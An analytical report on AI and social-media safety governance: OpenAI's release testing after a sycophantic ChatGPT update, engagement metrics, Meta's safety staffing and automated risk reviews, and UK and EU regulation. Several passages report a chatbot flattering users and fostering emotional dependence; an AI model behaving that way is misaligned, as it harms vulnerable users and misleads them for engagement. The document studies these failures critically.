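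That reassurance is weak. OpenAI had itself explained in November 2025 that bad answers in sensitive conversations are so rare, and its A/B tests so small, that the results have wide margins of error. A test on real users could easily miss a threefold increase in such answers. The simulated conversations exaggerate the danger on purpose, but they were better for detecting a change.

This evidence suggests that OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard test, but it's unclear whether a bad score would block a launch. None of the four reports gives a minimum score. OpenAI says its tests ensure that a model "meets our safety bar", so it may have a private threshold, and every model in the table may have cleared it. System cards also cover only models that OpenAI released, so readers can't tell from them whether a bad score ever stopped a release.

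None of the four reports has a section on sycophancy, even though OpenAI promised to make personality a possible reason to block a launch. The company may test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

OpenAI did better on its other promises. It now publishes safety reports for fairly minor updates and discloses results that got worse, which is how outsiders know about the self-harm score. The simulated conversations, introduced with GPT-5.3, also fill a gap, because they can reveal problems that emerge only after many messages. But the reports on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 mention neither an alpha phase nor what the hands-on testers thought, even though OpenAI had set out to correct its mistake of ignoring those testers.

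### Safeguards for people in distress and for teenagers

When the troubling conversations began, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed such signs, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

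OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

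These are rough figures. If the detection software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce an estimate of 0.05%. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse, since many would have been in distress without it.

OpenAI introduced parental controls that autumn. Parents could link their account to a teenager's to manage some settings and get an alert if the teenager seemed to be planning self-harm. The company then wrote rules for how its models should treat under-18s and introduced age prediction, which estimates whether a user is a minor. By May 2026 it was applying extra limits on sexual content and gore to users it believed were under 18.

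The default protections became more complete on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically moves people to the teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. In this version, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can set hours when it is unavailable.

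OpenAI acknowledges that its age prediction makes mistakes. Adults misidentified as teenagers can verify their age to have the restrictions removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Teenagers misidentified as adults have little reason to complain, so OpenAI will probably hear much less about those errors.

A safeguard for teenagers also wouldn't have reached many of the people in the Times investigation, who included an accountant, a corporate recruiter and a young mother. Adults' safety depends more on how the model behaves with all users. Some improvements to that behaviour seem to have little effect on which answers users prefer. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time, and reports that users had no meaningful preference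 between answers with and without them.

### How much return visits mattered

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which some staff found controversial because they had judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the sycophantic version had stood out in A/B tests partly because it brought people back.

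OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson said the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made the chatbot flattering on purpose and blames an error in training and testing. He talked with people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies and found that they were not thinking about user retention at all.

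He is probably right about the trainers' intentions, but a company can favour engagement without anyone training a model for it. If engineers produce many versions and managers choose among them partly by how often users return, the most flattering version has an advantage.

Return visits are an especially poor guide to the welfare of vulnerable users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes. Either way, a company that measures success by return visits would take heavy use by many of its worst-off users as a sign that the product was serving them especially well.

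OpenAI still pursued engagement after releasing the safer model. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo, as reported, included no call for weaker safeguards, but anyone who proposed a less agreeable chatbot that winter would have been arguing against a company target.

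### Why tests for catastrophic risks had more power

OpenAI already had a formal process for assessing much rarer dangers before release. Its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Staff test what a model can do, and if it reaches a level called High, the company applies extra safeguards. The tests for GPT-5.5 Instant included 350 virology questions and another 108 questions about laboratory procedures that 19 scientists with doctorates had also answered for comparison.

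OpenAI also handles doubt differently in the two kinds of testing. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. When testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and when GPT-5.6's self-harm score fell, OpenAI released the models and kept monitoring them.

Some of this difference is justified. A company can roll back a flattering chatbot in a day but can't recall a pathogen, so the argument for gradual release is much stronger for most everyday faults than for biological risks. A virology answer is also easier to grade than a long conversation with someone who may be unwell. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

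OpenAI's explanation is that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. This is only partly convincing. In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how that technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI later parted ways with Replika and banned developers from using its models for adult content, but it did not apply the lesson to ChatGPT's release tests. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

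OpenAI's safety tests also focused on malicious people using the model to hurt others. But the user in a sycophantic conversation means no harm and may be the only victim. ChatGPT also loses very few customers by refusing to help with a pathogen, while making it less agreeable changes something that millions of people like about it. Nobody at OpenAI has given this as a reason, but it would make it harder to defend, inside the company, letting a test block a release over personality than over biology.

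The formal tests have also grown partly in response to failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict controls on training that the company added after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then required its most capable model in cybersecurity to pass tests before its own staff could use it widely, and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. In August 2026, it planned to wait until after launch to investigate an unexplained fall in a self-harm score, where simulated conversations and tests on real users disagreed. It could instead hold the model back, as it did with the cybersecurity model, until staff had worked out why the results differed.

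## Who works on safety and who can stop a launch

OpenAI's testers could say that the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but they had no power to hold it back. In public arguments about safety staffing, critics often cite how many people a company has laid off, and the company replies with how many it still employs. Outsiders can't tell from either figure what those people do or whether anyone has to listen to them.

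### Counting safety staff

Facebook had about 10,000 people working on safety and security in late 2017, when Congress was questioning it about Russian interference in the 2016 election. By the end of 2018 it had about 30,000, roughly half of whom reviewed content. The total was about 40,000 in January 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024), and the company said it had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016.

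Between those dates, much of the industry laid people off. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced 10,000 more cuts the following March, but these covered every kind of work. X, formerly Twitter, is one of the few companies whose safety cuts outsiders can examine in detail, because Australia's eSafety Commissioner demanded the figures:

| X's trust and safety staff | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
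|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on X's own staff | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Everyone, including other roles | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

X's total safety staff fell by 30%, but it lost four-fifths of its safety engineers. Moderators deal with posts one at a time, while engineers can change the product so that fewer people see or write abusive posts. After these cuts, X could still respond to reports, but it had far fewer people who could build preventive safeguards.

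In March 2026, Meta said it would soon rely less on moderators from contractors such as Accenture and more on AI to find and remove posts (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). A year earlier, it had reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas (Allyn and Bond, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, 2025). If Meta is right, its moderation could improve even with fewer moderators.

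eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that in September 2025 two makers of AI companions, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation. Character.AI had 37 people for a reported 25 million active users, or about one for every 680,000. Meta has 40,000 people for more than three billion users, or about one for every 75,000, though that total includes security staff and contractors, and a social network has many more public posts to review.

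Nomi confirmed only two user reports about self-harm in three months, compared with 642 at Character.AI. Nomi is much smaller, but a company with nobody dedicated to reviewing reports will probably confirm few of them, however dangerous its product is. Google and Apple did not tell the regulator how many trust and safety staff they had, according to eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts*.

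### Requests for staff at Meta

In April 2019 David Ginsberg, a Meta executive, asked Zuckerberg for 24 engineers, researchers and other staff to study and reduce loneliness and compulsive use on Facebook and Instagram. A week later Susan Li, now Meta's finance chief, told him the project was "not funded" because of staffing constraints. Mosseri also declined to pay for it. These emails come from a New York Times analysis of court filings, reprinted in West Hawaii Today (2024).

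Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, tried again in August 2021. He called Meta's work on young people's well-being "understaffed and fragmented" and asked for 45 people, including 20 engineers. In November he reduced the request to 32 people, none of them engineers. Without engineers, the team could have done research and given advice but would have depended on other teams to build anything.

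Claims Journal reports that three other senior executives supported Clegg's plan, including Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Sandberg warned him of budget problems across the company. Meta added more than 13,000 jobs that year, so the 45 Clegg requested would have been about one in 290 of them. The emails Congress released include no reply from Zuckerberg and don't show whether Meta hired anyone after the second request.

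Managers everywhere ask for more staff than they get, so a refusal is only weak evidence of neglect. A Meta executive made a similar point at a trial in Tennessee in August 2026, testifying that the safety teams were well funded and that such documents were internal advocacy (Hughes, 2026, *Meta executive defends internal documents on child safety at Tennessee trial*). But Meta had been more ambitious about attracting teenagers. In November 2016, an employee emailed executives that the company's overall goal was "total teen time spent" and that the teams involved should put at least 50% more people on projects for teenagers.

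The emails also suggest that even four senior executives together lacked the authority to decide, since their support for the 45 people was not enough. Béjar told the jury in Oakland that product changes at Meta happened only if Zuckerberg ordered them. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026).

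### Advice and veto

Giving a safety team a veto, rather than only an advisory role, shifts the burden of proof from the team to the people who want to launch. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is before a launch, because whoever has the burden of proof is then likely to lose.

Meta's safety staff often seem to have advised on product decisions without having the final say. In 2020, five teams recommended private accounts for teenagers, but the growth team objected and the company did not launch them. According to LexisNexis, the head of child safety policy objected to romantic AI characters under 18 in January 2024, and Meta's global safety head agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating them. Their need to push for this suggests that they could not make the decision themselves.

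Even a formal veto is weak if the reviewer reports to the head of growth, who can influence the reviewer's pay and settle disagreements privately. If the reviewer reports to someone outside the product organisation, overruling them means taking the dispute to a more senior executive or the board, which is more likely to leave a record.

A board can't watch every launch, though. Meta has an independent board committee for privacy and product compliance that meets at least quarterly. The company carries out tens of thousands of risk reviews a year, so at least 5,000 would typically take place between meetings. The committee can check whether the process works, but it has to leave almost all the decisions to others. OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay releases in September 2024, seven months before the sycophantic update, but that authority is of little use if nobody tells the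 committee about a problem.

A veto can also make reviewers too cautious, because they take the blame for harms they let through but seldom for useful features they block. Slow reviews also delay safeguards, since a safeguard is itself a change to the product.

A veto over launches also does not help with a product that is already out. Blocking a release in 2020 could not have protected teenagers on Instagram, because their accounts were already public. Safety staff needed the power to make the company change that setting, or the engineers and budget to change it themselves.

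### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, Meta's risk reviewers had something close to a veto, since a new feature could not reach billions of users until they approved it. Meta's 2012 agreement with the FTC required privacy reviews. Meta began to weaken the reviewers' power in early 2025. An internal post said that product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to launch, according to The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases*. Executives complained that the reviews had slowed launches.

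That May, Allyn and Bond revealed a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project, and in most cases an AI system would immediately list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met these requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, only when a project involved new risks or the product team wanted more feedback.

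Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and it audited the system's decisions. Its internal documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. In October it cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the executive responsible for product compliance, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes, as Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

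*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) gives the company's fullest defence. Experts used to spend hours collecting information and completing standard forms before a review could start. The software now fills in much of this and can spot a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is presumably easier to fix. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy, which sounds like more human involvement than the 2025 documents described.

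These are real advantages, since a reviewer who spends less time on forms has more time to think about how a predator might use a feature. But the system depends on the information the product team provides. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

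If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, the software would decide 27,000. If it wrongly cleared one project in 1,000, it would make 27 mistakes a year. Tired human reviewers might make more. Protti gives no error rate for the software or the reviewers, so his claim of "dramatically better outcomes" is hard to assess.

Meta could also have automated its reviewers' paperwork without taking away their authority. The software could have prepared each case, and a person outside the product team could still have made the final decision.

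### A team for the coming lawsuits

George Volichenko, the data scientist who testified about Instagram's break reminder, said his manager told him that their team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits", according to Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). He said everything he saw seemed to support this, including how little freedom the team had.

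His team had argued for turning the reminder on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval because, he testified, "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* adds that managers feared a large drop in those metrics, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors. According to Volichenko, the reminder's low use did not cause similar alarm.

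A team set up for legal protection can still make users safer, because a safer product may be the best defence against a lawsuit. But a company can also point to a safety tool in court even if hardly anyone uses it. If the team's purpose was to give the company such a tool, it made sense for the manager to tell Volichenko not to worry about the figures.

Volichenko conceded to Meta's lawyer that the tiny share of teenagers using the tool still meant hundreds of thousands of people, and that the team's internal announcement about it had been accurate. He complained instead that the goal had been too modest. He had spent less than a year on the team and was repeating one manager's remark. Mosseri objected to judging Instagram by a single feature when it had launched many. Meta made the reminder a default in 2024.

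### Why a company may prefer not to know

Volichenko also testified that Instagram staff routinely marked documents as attorney-client privileged when the company wanted to keep them private, according to The Next Web. This privilege lets a company withhold genuine requests for legal advice from the people suing it. It does not cover ordinary research, so a study that finds harm can become evidence that the company knew about the harm.

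Suppose there is a 30% chance that a feature seriously harms users, and that a study would reliably show whether it does. If the feature is harmful and the company never studied it, lawsuits cost the company $5 million. If the company learned of the harm from a study and did nothing, the lawsuits cost $50 million. Fixing the feature costs $10 million and prevents the lawsuits.

| What the company does | Expected cost, leaving out the study itself |
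|---|---|
| Does not look | $1.5 million |
| Looks, and fixes any harm it finds | $3 million |
| Looks, and ignores any harm it finds | $15 million |

With these numbers, a company that cares only about money will not study the feature. If courts charged the full $50 million to companies that should have done the study and didn't, skipping it would also cost $15 million, and doing it would be the cheapest choice.

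After Haugen's testimony in October 2021, Zuckerberg warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it is "safer not to look at all" (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He said Meta would continue its research anyway. However, in an email to Sandberg and Clegg that year, he suggested that Meta do less of this work and observed that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. Platformer reports that Meta sharply cut back its internal research after Haugen's disclosures. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states requires it to share data with an independent research foundation.

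Zuckerberg's warning was fair, since a company that had done no research would have had no findings for Haugen to disclose. But Meta had stopped at least one study before her disclosures. In 2020, in a project called Mercury, it examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and an employee asked whether this would make the company look like tobacco firms that had kept quiet about cigarettes. This account comes from *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a summary of claims by people suing Meta, published by The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group.

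Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Staff had argued that negative media coverage had influenced the participants. This concern is reasonable because participants know they have given up an app, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better without it. Still, it was a reason to design a better study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those with no expectations improved too.

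Two former researchers on Meta's virtual reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, described a more systematic practice to the Senate in September 2025. Savage wrote in her answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, that Meta's lawyers rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including what kinds of harm children were suffering in virtual reality. She wrote that they also rewrote survey questions, removed findings from reports and controlled who could read them. Savage was the team's only researcher focused on young people, but the lawyers never let her study children under 13 while Meta was preparing to lower its minimum age from 13 to 10, so she looked for evidence of harm in public app reviews.

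*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* gives a similar account. Sattizahn says lawyers told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that, with rare exceptions, they edited every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. He also says that his team interviewed a family in Germany, with the mother's consent, and that Meta erased the evidence they gathered of sexual harm to her child.

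Meta disputes most of this. It says lawyers only advise and never edit results, and that research leaders choose the studies. It neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in Germany, but said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Both researchers reply that the law did not apply, because they had not interviewed the child or recorded anything that identified him. Outsiders would need to see the original notes to judge that claim.

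Meta also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The researchers don't deny that such studies took place, and Sattizahn says he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of them. They allege that lawyers kept material out of the studies, and the number of approved studies doesn't show whether they did. Drafts from before and after legal review would be much better evidence. Mosseri denied in court that he knew of any policy of letting lawyers scrub internal presentations. "I am not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post.

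### Whether compliance staff make a company more proactive

As governments pass online safety laws, companies need people who can demonstrate compliance. Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* cites jobs data indicating that one in five new trust and safety roles in 2025 would be in policy and compliance. Compliance professionals are filling many of these posts instead of people with long trust and safety experience. One year's share can't show how fast the field is changing, but Citron and Waldman likewise argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance work, and that paperwork has replaced collaboration to make products safer.

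In his earlier fieldwork on privacy at technology companies, Ari Waldman found that a broad legal duty could become a set of forms, training courses and assessments that a company completes without changing its products much. Regulators may then accept the completed forms as proof of compliance. A document shown to the Oakland jury described something similar at Meta, with the company sometimes accepting a fine and sometimes complying "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he did not remember whether he had written it.

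Still, compliance staff have an advantage Volichenko's team lacked, because ignoring them can be illegal. The FTC agreement forced Meta to review privacy before a launch instead of waiting for a scandal to make the problem urgent. When Meta automated its reviews, it kept decisions about products and data in the European Union with its Irish headquarters, probably because the EU's rules are stricter.

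Compliance can therefore make a company proactive about the harms that a law names, but it gives staff little reason to look for others. It also matters whether the law requires a feature or a result. A law requiring Instagram to offer teenagers a break reminder would have let a compliance officer approve the version that almost nobody turned on. If the law had instead required the company to show that a certain share of teenagers took breaks, the officer would have had to tell the product team that the reminder was failing.

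## What safety regulation has changed

A company can overrule its own safety team with little consequence, but ignoring a legal duty can be expensive. Three laws in Britain and the European Union use this pressure to make companies address safety during design, before a product reaches the public. Companies have made many changes since then, especially for children, but it is harder to show that the laws caused those changes or that children are safer.

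### What a company must do before a launch

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, in full effect since September 2021, is mainly about default protections. It explains what data protection law requires of online services that children are likely to use, and Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces it. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and services where users can see one another's content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Act and publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures. The EU's Digital Services Act took full effect in 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on the largest services, which must also pay for a yearly outside audit.

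| Law | Who has these duties | What the company must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Age Appropriate Design Code | Services that children in the UK are likely to use | Assess in writing the risks of using children's data, and set privacy to high by default unless there is a compelling reason not to |
| Online Safety Act | Search engines and services where users share content | Assess the risks of illegal content, and of content harmful to children if they are likely to use the service; assess them again before any significant change |
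| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks to minors, public health, elections and more, both yearly and before adding a feature likely to affect them critically; then reduce those risks |

None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a product before launch. The company assesses its own product, and it has a reason to be lenient, because some of Ofcom's recommended measures apply only to harms that a service rates as medium or high risk. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that the regulator collected more than 100 risk assessments and found unacceptable problems with many of them. Many companies changed their ratings after Ofcom objected, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, did so in several key areas. The companies probably would not have made those corrections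 through internal review alone.

Ofcom can also investigate whether a company assessed the risks properly, but so far it has done so after the launch. Instagram added Instants, a feature for sending disappearing photos, in May 2026. In October, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks beforehand. This was its first investigation of Meta under the Act (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). Meta says it assessed the risks and briefed Ofcom before the launch. It also points to safeguards such as blocking screenshots and forwarding, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. People had been using the feature for nearly five months before the investigation began. A penalty could make Meta more careful with its next feature, but it would come too late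 for anyone Instants had already harmed.

### Counting what companies changed

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) was one of the first comprehensive attempts to find out what these laws had achieved. Steve Wood is a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, which wrote the Design Code. He searched news reports and the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes meant to improve children's privacy or safety. He counted each change separately, even when one press release announced several. He found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024: 61 by Meta, 31 by TikTok, 25 by Google and 11 by Snap.

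| Type of change | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| By default | 63 | Private accounts, location sharing switched off |
| User tools | 37 | Parental controls, comment filters |
| Information | 21 | Privacy notices that children can understand |
| Support | 7 | Ways to report a post or get help |

Companies made 42 changes in 2021, more than in any other year, and 25 of those were changes to defaults. They announced 21 of the 25 in the summer or early autumn, around the time the Design Code took full effect. In the previous four years, they had made only 12 default changes.

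Wood also wrote to 50 companies, including makers of games and AI products, to ask what they had changed and why. Eight replied, none fully. People told his team about other changes, some major, that companies had never announced. The 128 changes are therefore those that four companies chose to publicise, and they may differ from the unannounced ones.

Wood concludes that regulation is driving significant changes. The timing of the changes supports him, but the announcements offer little evidence. Only five mentioned any law, and none mentioned the Design Code, to which he attributes much of the 2021 peak. He suggests that companies avoid crediting a law because doing so might encourage legislators to pass more. This is plausible, but the announcements would then look much the same whether or not the Code had caused the changes. Companies also faced other pressures. In April 2024, for example,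 Snap switched off a feature that ranked users' friends, amid concern that it was making children anxious.

Instagram's private accounts are a better test, because the internal record shows what the company wanted before the deadline. In August 2020 Meta accepted its growth team's objections and did not make private accounts the default for teenagers. The Code's one-year transition period began the following month. In July 2021, about five weeks before the period ended, Instagram introduced the partial version for new users. The legal deadline is a good explanation for why Meta accepted a loss of engagement that it had refused 11 months earlier.

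The Code is not the only possible explanation, because Instagram also made the change in the US, where the Code has no force and Congress was pressing the company about children. Meta may have found it simpler to use one design in many countries, in which case the Code protected children far outside Britain, or it may have been responding to American politicians. An internal email that gave the Code as the reason would be better evidence than any count of announcements.

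A count of changes is an even weaker measure of harm, because it gives every change the same weight. If Instagram introduced ten optional tools and each attracted about 0.165% of teenagers, as its break reminder did, together they would reach at most 1.65% of teenagers but add ten to the count. A private account setting that 80% of new users kept would add only one, even though it would reach far more teenagers.

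### From defaults to user tools

Wood's second study covers 2024 to 2026 and a much wider group of 70 platforms, including chatbots and games. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity that helped produce the study, reports 108 changes in its summary, *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026). Only five platforms answered Wood's questions, an even worse response than in the first study, and several large ones said they lacked the resources.

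At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, user tools, led by parental controls, had overtaken defaults as the most common type of change. Defaults were still the most common type on the other platforms, largely because many had introduced age assurance. Posos Devrani (2026) suggests in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* that the newer platforms are doing what the big four did years ago, while the big four now focus on changes that are easier to announce and harder to verify.

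A more innocent explanation is that Wood counted additions, and a company that made accounts private in 2021 can't add the same protection again in 2025. The totals don't show that anyone removed a default. They also don't measure how much each change matters. Teen Accounts, which Instagram launched in 2024, was a bigger step than most of the defaults before it.

But the largest companies still had defaults they could add. Ofcom's code on illegal content recommends that services stop suggesting children as contacts to adults they don't know, and stop prompting children to add strangers. Snap agreed to do this by default only in May 2026, after Ofcom had written to five companies with a list of demands. The charity NSPCC had already obtained police figures linking Snapchat to 40% of online grooming offences in which the platform was known. Ofcom expected Snap to finish by the end of the summer,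 but Snap was only starting the roll-out in early November, according to Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Meta agreed to build AI tools that detect sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers, but had not agreed to the measure on contact suggestions.

These suggestions help a social network grow, which probably explains the reluctance. Parental controls threaten engagement much less because so few parents use them. A company that has to show a regulator some progress but wants to keep its users has good reason to choose parental controls.

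### Does a safe harbour turn the minimum into a maximum?

Section 49 of the Online Safety Act gives companies a safe harbour. If a company takes the measures in Ofcom's code, the law treats it as having met its duty to protect users. Posos Devrani wants Parliament to repeal this rule because it makes the codes "ceilings rather than floors". Wood's second report also recommends removing it.

Suppose Ofcom's code lists ten measures for a messaging app. The company adopts all ten, and its risk assessment then finds a problem the code doesn't address. The safe harbour does not cover the duty to assess risks, so the company has to record the problem. But it has already met its duty to protect users by adopting the measures, so fixing the problem would cost money and bring no further protection from enforcement by Ofcom. If the company left it unfixed, the Act would have produced the same kind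 of documented, neglected warning that safety teams at Meta and OpenAI produced without it.

A safe harbour does have advantages. "Keep children safe" is a vague instruction, and a start-up with two engineers needs to know when it has done enough. Companies can also depart from the code if they record what they did instead and how it meets the duty. Ofcom can raise the standard by updating its codes. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in November it strengthened its rules on child sexual abuse material.

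Ofcom can update the code only after it has learned of a harm, gathered evidence and consulted on a rule. A company that follows the code therefore gets protection sooner for familiar harms than for new ones, which only its own staff may know about.

It seems doubtful that the shift to user tools is a sign that companies already take every measure the codes recommend, as Posos Devrani suggests. The shift covers a period that began in 2024, before the codes applied, and Meta still lacked one of the recommended measures. Getting the largest companies to adopt the remaining measures may be more urgent than repealing the safe harbour, which would matter more for a company that already takes them all.

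Ofcom has also persuaded some companies to do more than the Act requires. Meta, Roblox, Snap and YouTube agreed to tell it whenever they complete a risk assessment for a significant change, while TikTok said it would do so where required. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* describes this as gold-plating the law. Such promises can help because Ofcom may now hear of a feature before children use it. But a company can withdraw a promise, and TikTok and YouTube made no new promises about their feeds, which they say are already safe.

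### What children say has changed

Ofcom surveyed children in spring 2025 and again that November and December, a few months after the duties to protect children took effect. In both surveys, about seven in ten 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing or hearing harmful content online in the previous four weeks. The share who recalled bullying content rose from 58% to 62%.

This is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that the Act failed. Four months is a short time to rebuild a recommendation system, and there was no comparable group of British children who weren't covered by the law. Publicity about the Act may also have made children more willing to call something harmful. Still, unlike a list of announcements, these surveys measure what the law is supposed to change.

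The Act's most visible effect has been the spread of age checks. Sites that allow pornography must use a method that is "highly effective" at telling adults from children, such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that 32 services carried out more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, up from 3 million in the first half. The ten most popular pornography sites in the UK all now have age checks.

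Evidence on how many children get around the checks is mixed. In one Ofcom survey, only 5% of children said that in the past six months they had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to reach content or features meant for older people. Posos Devrani cites research by the charity Internet Matters in which almost half of children thought the checks were easy to bypass and around a third said they had done it. More than a quarter of parents had let their children bypass them.

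The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ofcom's 5% counts only VPN use, while a child can also borrow an adult's identity document or get a parent to sit in front of the camera. Ofcom also warns that its figure may be too low because children may not admit to using a VPN. But even if the higher figure of a third is right, two-thirds say they have not bypassed a check, and checks can do some good without stopping everyone.

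Children can also switch to sites that don't check age. Almost half of the pornography sites that children visited in an Ofcom study had no age checks, and some sites without checks grew more popular as users left the ones that complied. Some social media companies estimate users' ages from their behaviour on the app, and Ofcom has serious doubts about several of these systems. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that 11 of the 70 platforms in Wood's second study still only asked users their age.

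### Fines that nobody collects

By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a parliamentary committee in *Online Safety Act* that only two of the 11 companies fined had paid. They had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the money. Most of the companies are small and based abroad, and Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site merely because a fine is unpaid.

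An investigation can change a company's behaviour even if nobody collects the fine, although an uncollected fine does not make the company bear a larger share of the harm. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, and the provider introduced age checks. Judging by Griffiths's total, it had not paid a month later, although its deadline may not have passed. Website owners may fear losing their British visitors more than being pursued for a fine.

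The big companies, by contrast, have British assets that a court could seize. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. Meta took in about $90 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, so its maximum could be many times the $1 billion in penalties it once anticipated for scam advertisements. Ofcom has not yet shown that it would fine a company this size anything close to the maximum.

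The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act in 2026, and it is investigating whether platforms properly assessed risks to minors and risks from addictive design. LSE reports that enforcement has intensified in Britain and the EU this year, but that Wood has not yet found evidence of a broader change in companies' strategies.

### Chatbots between the rules

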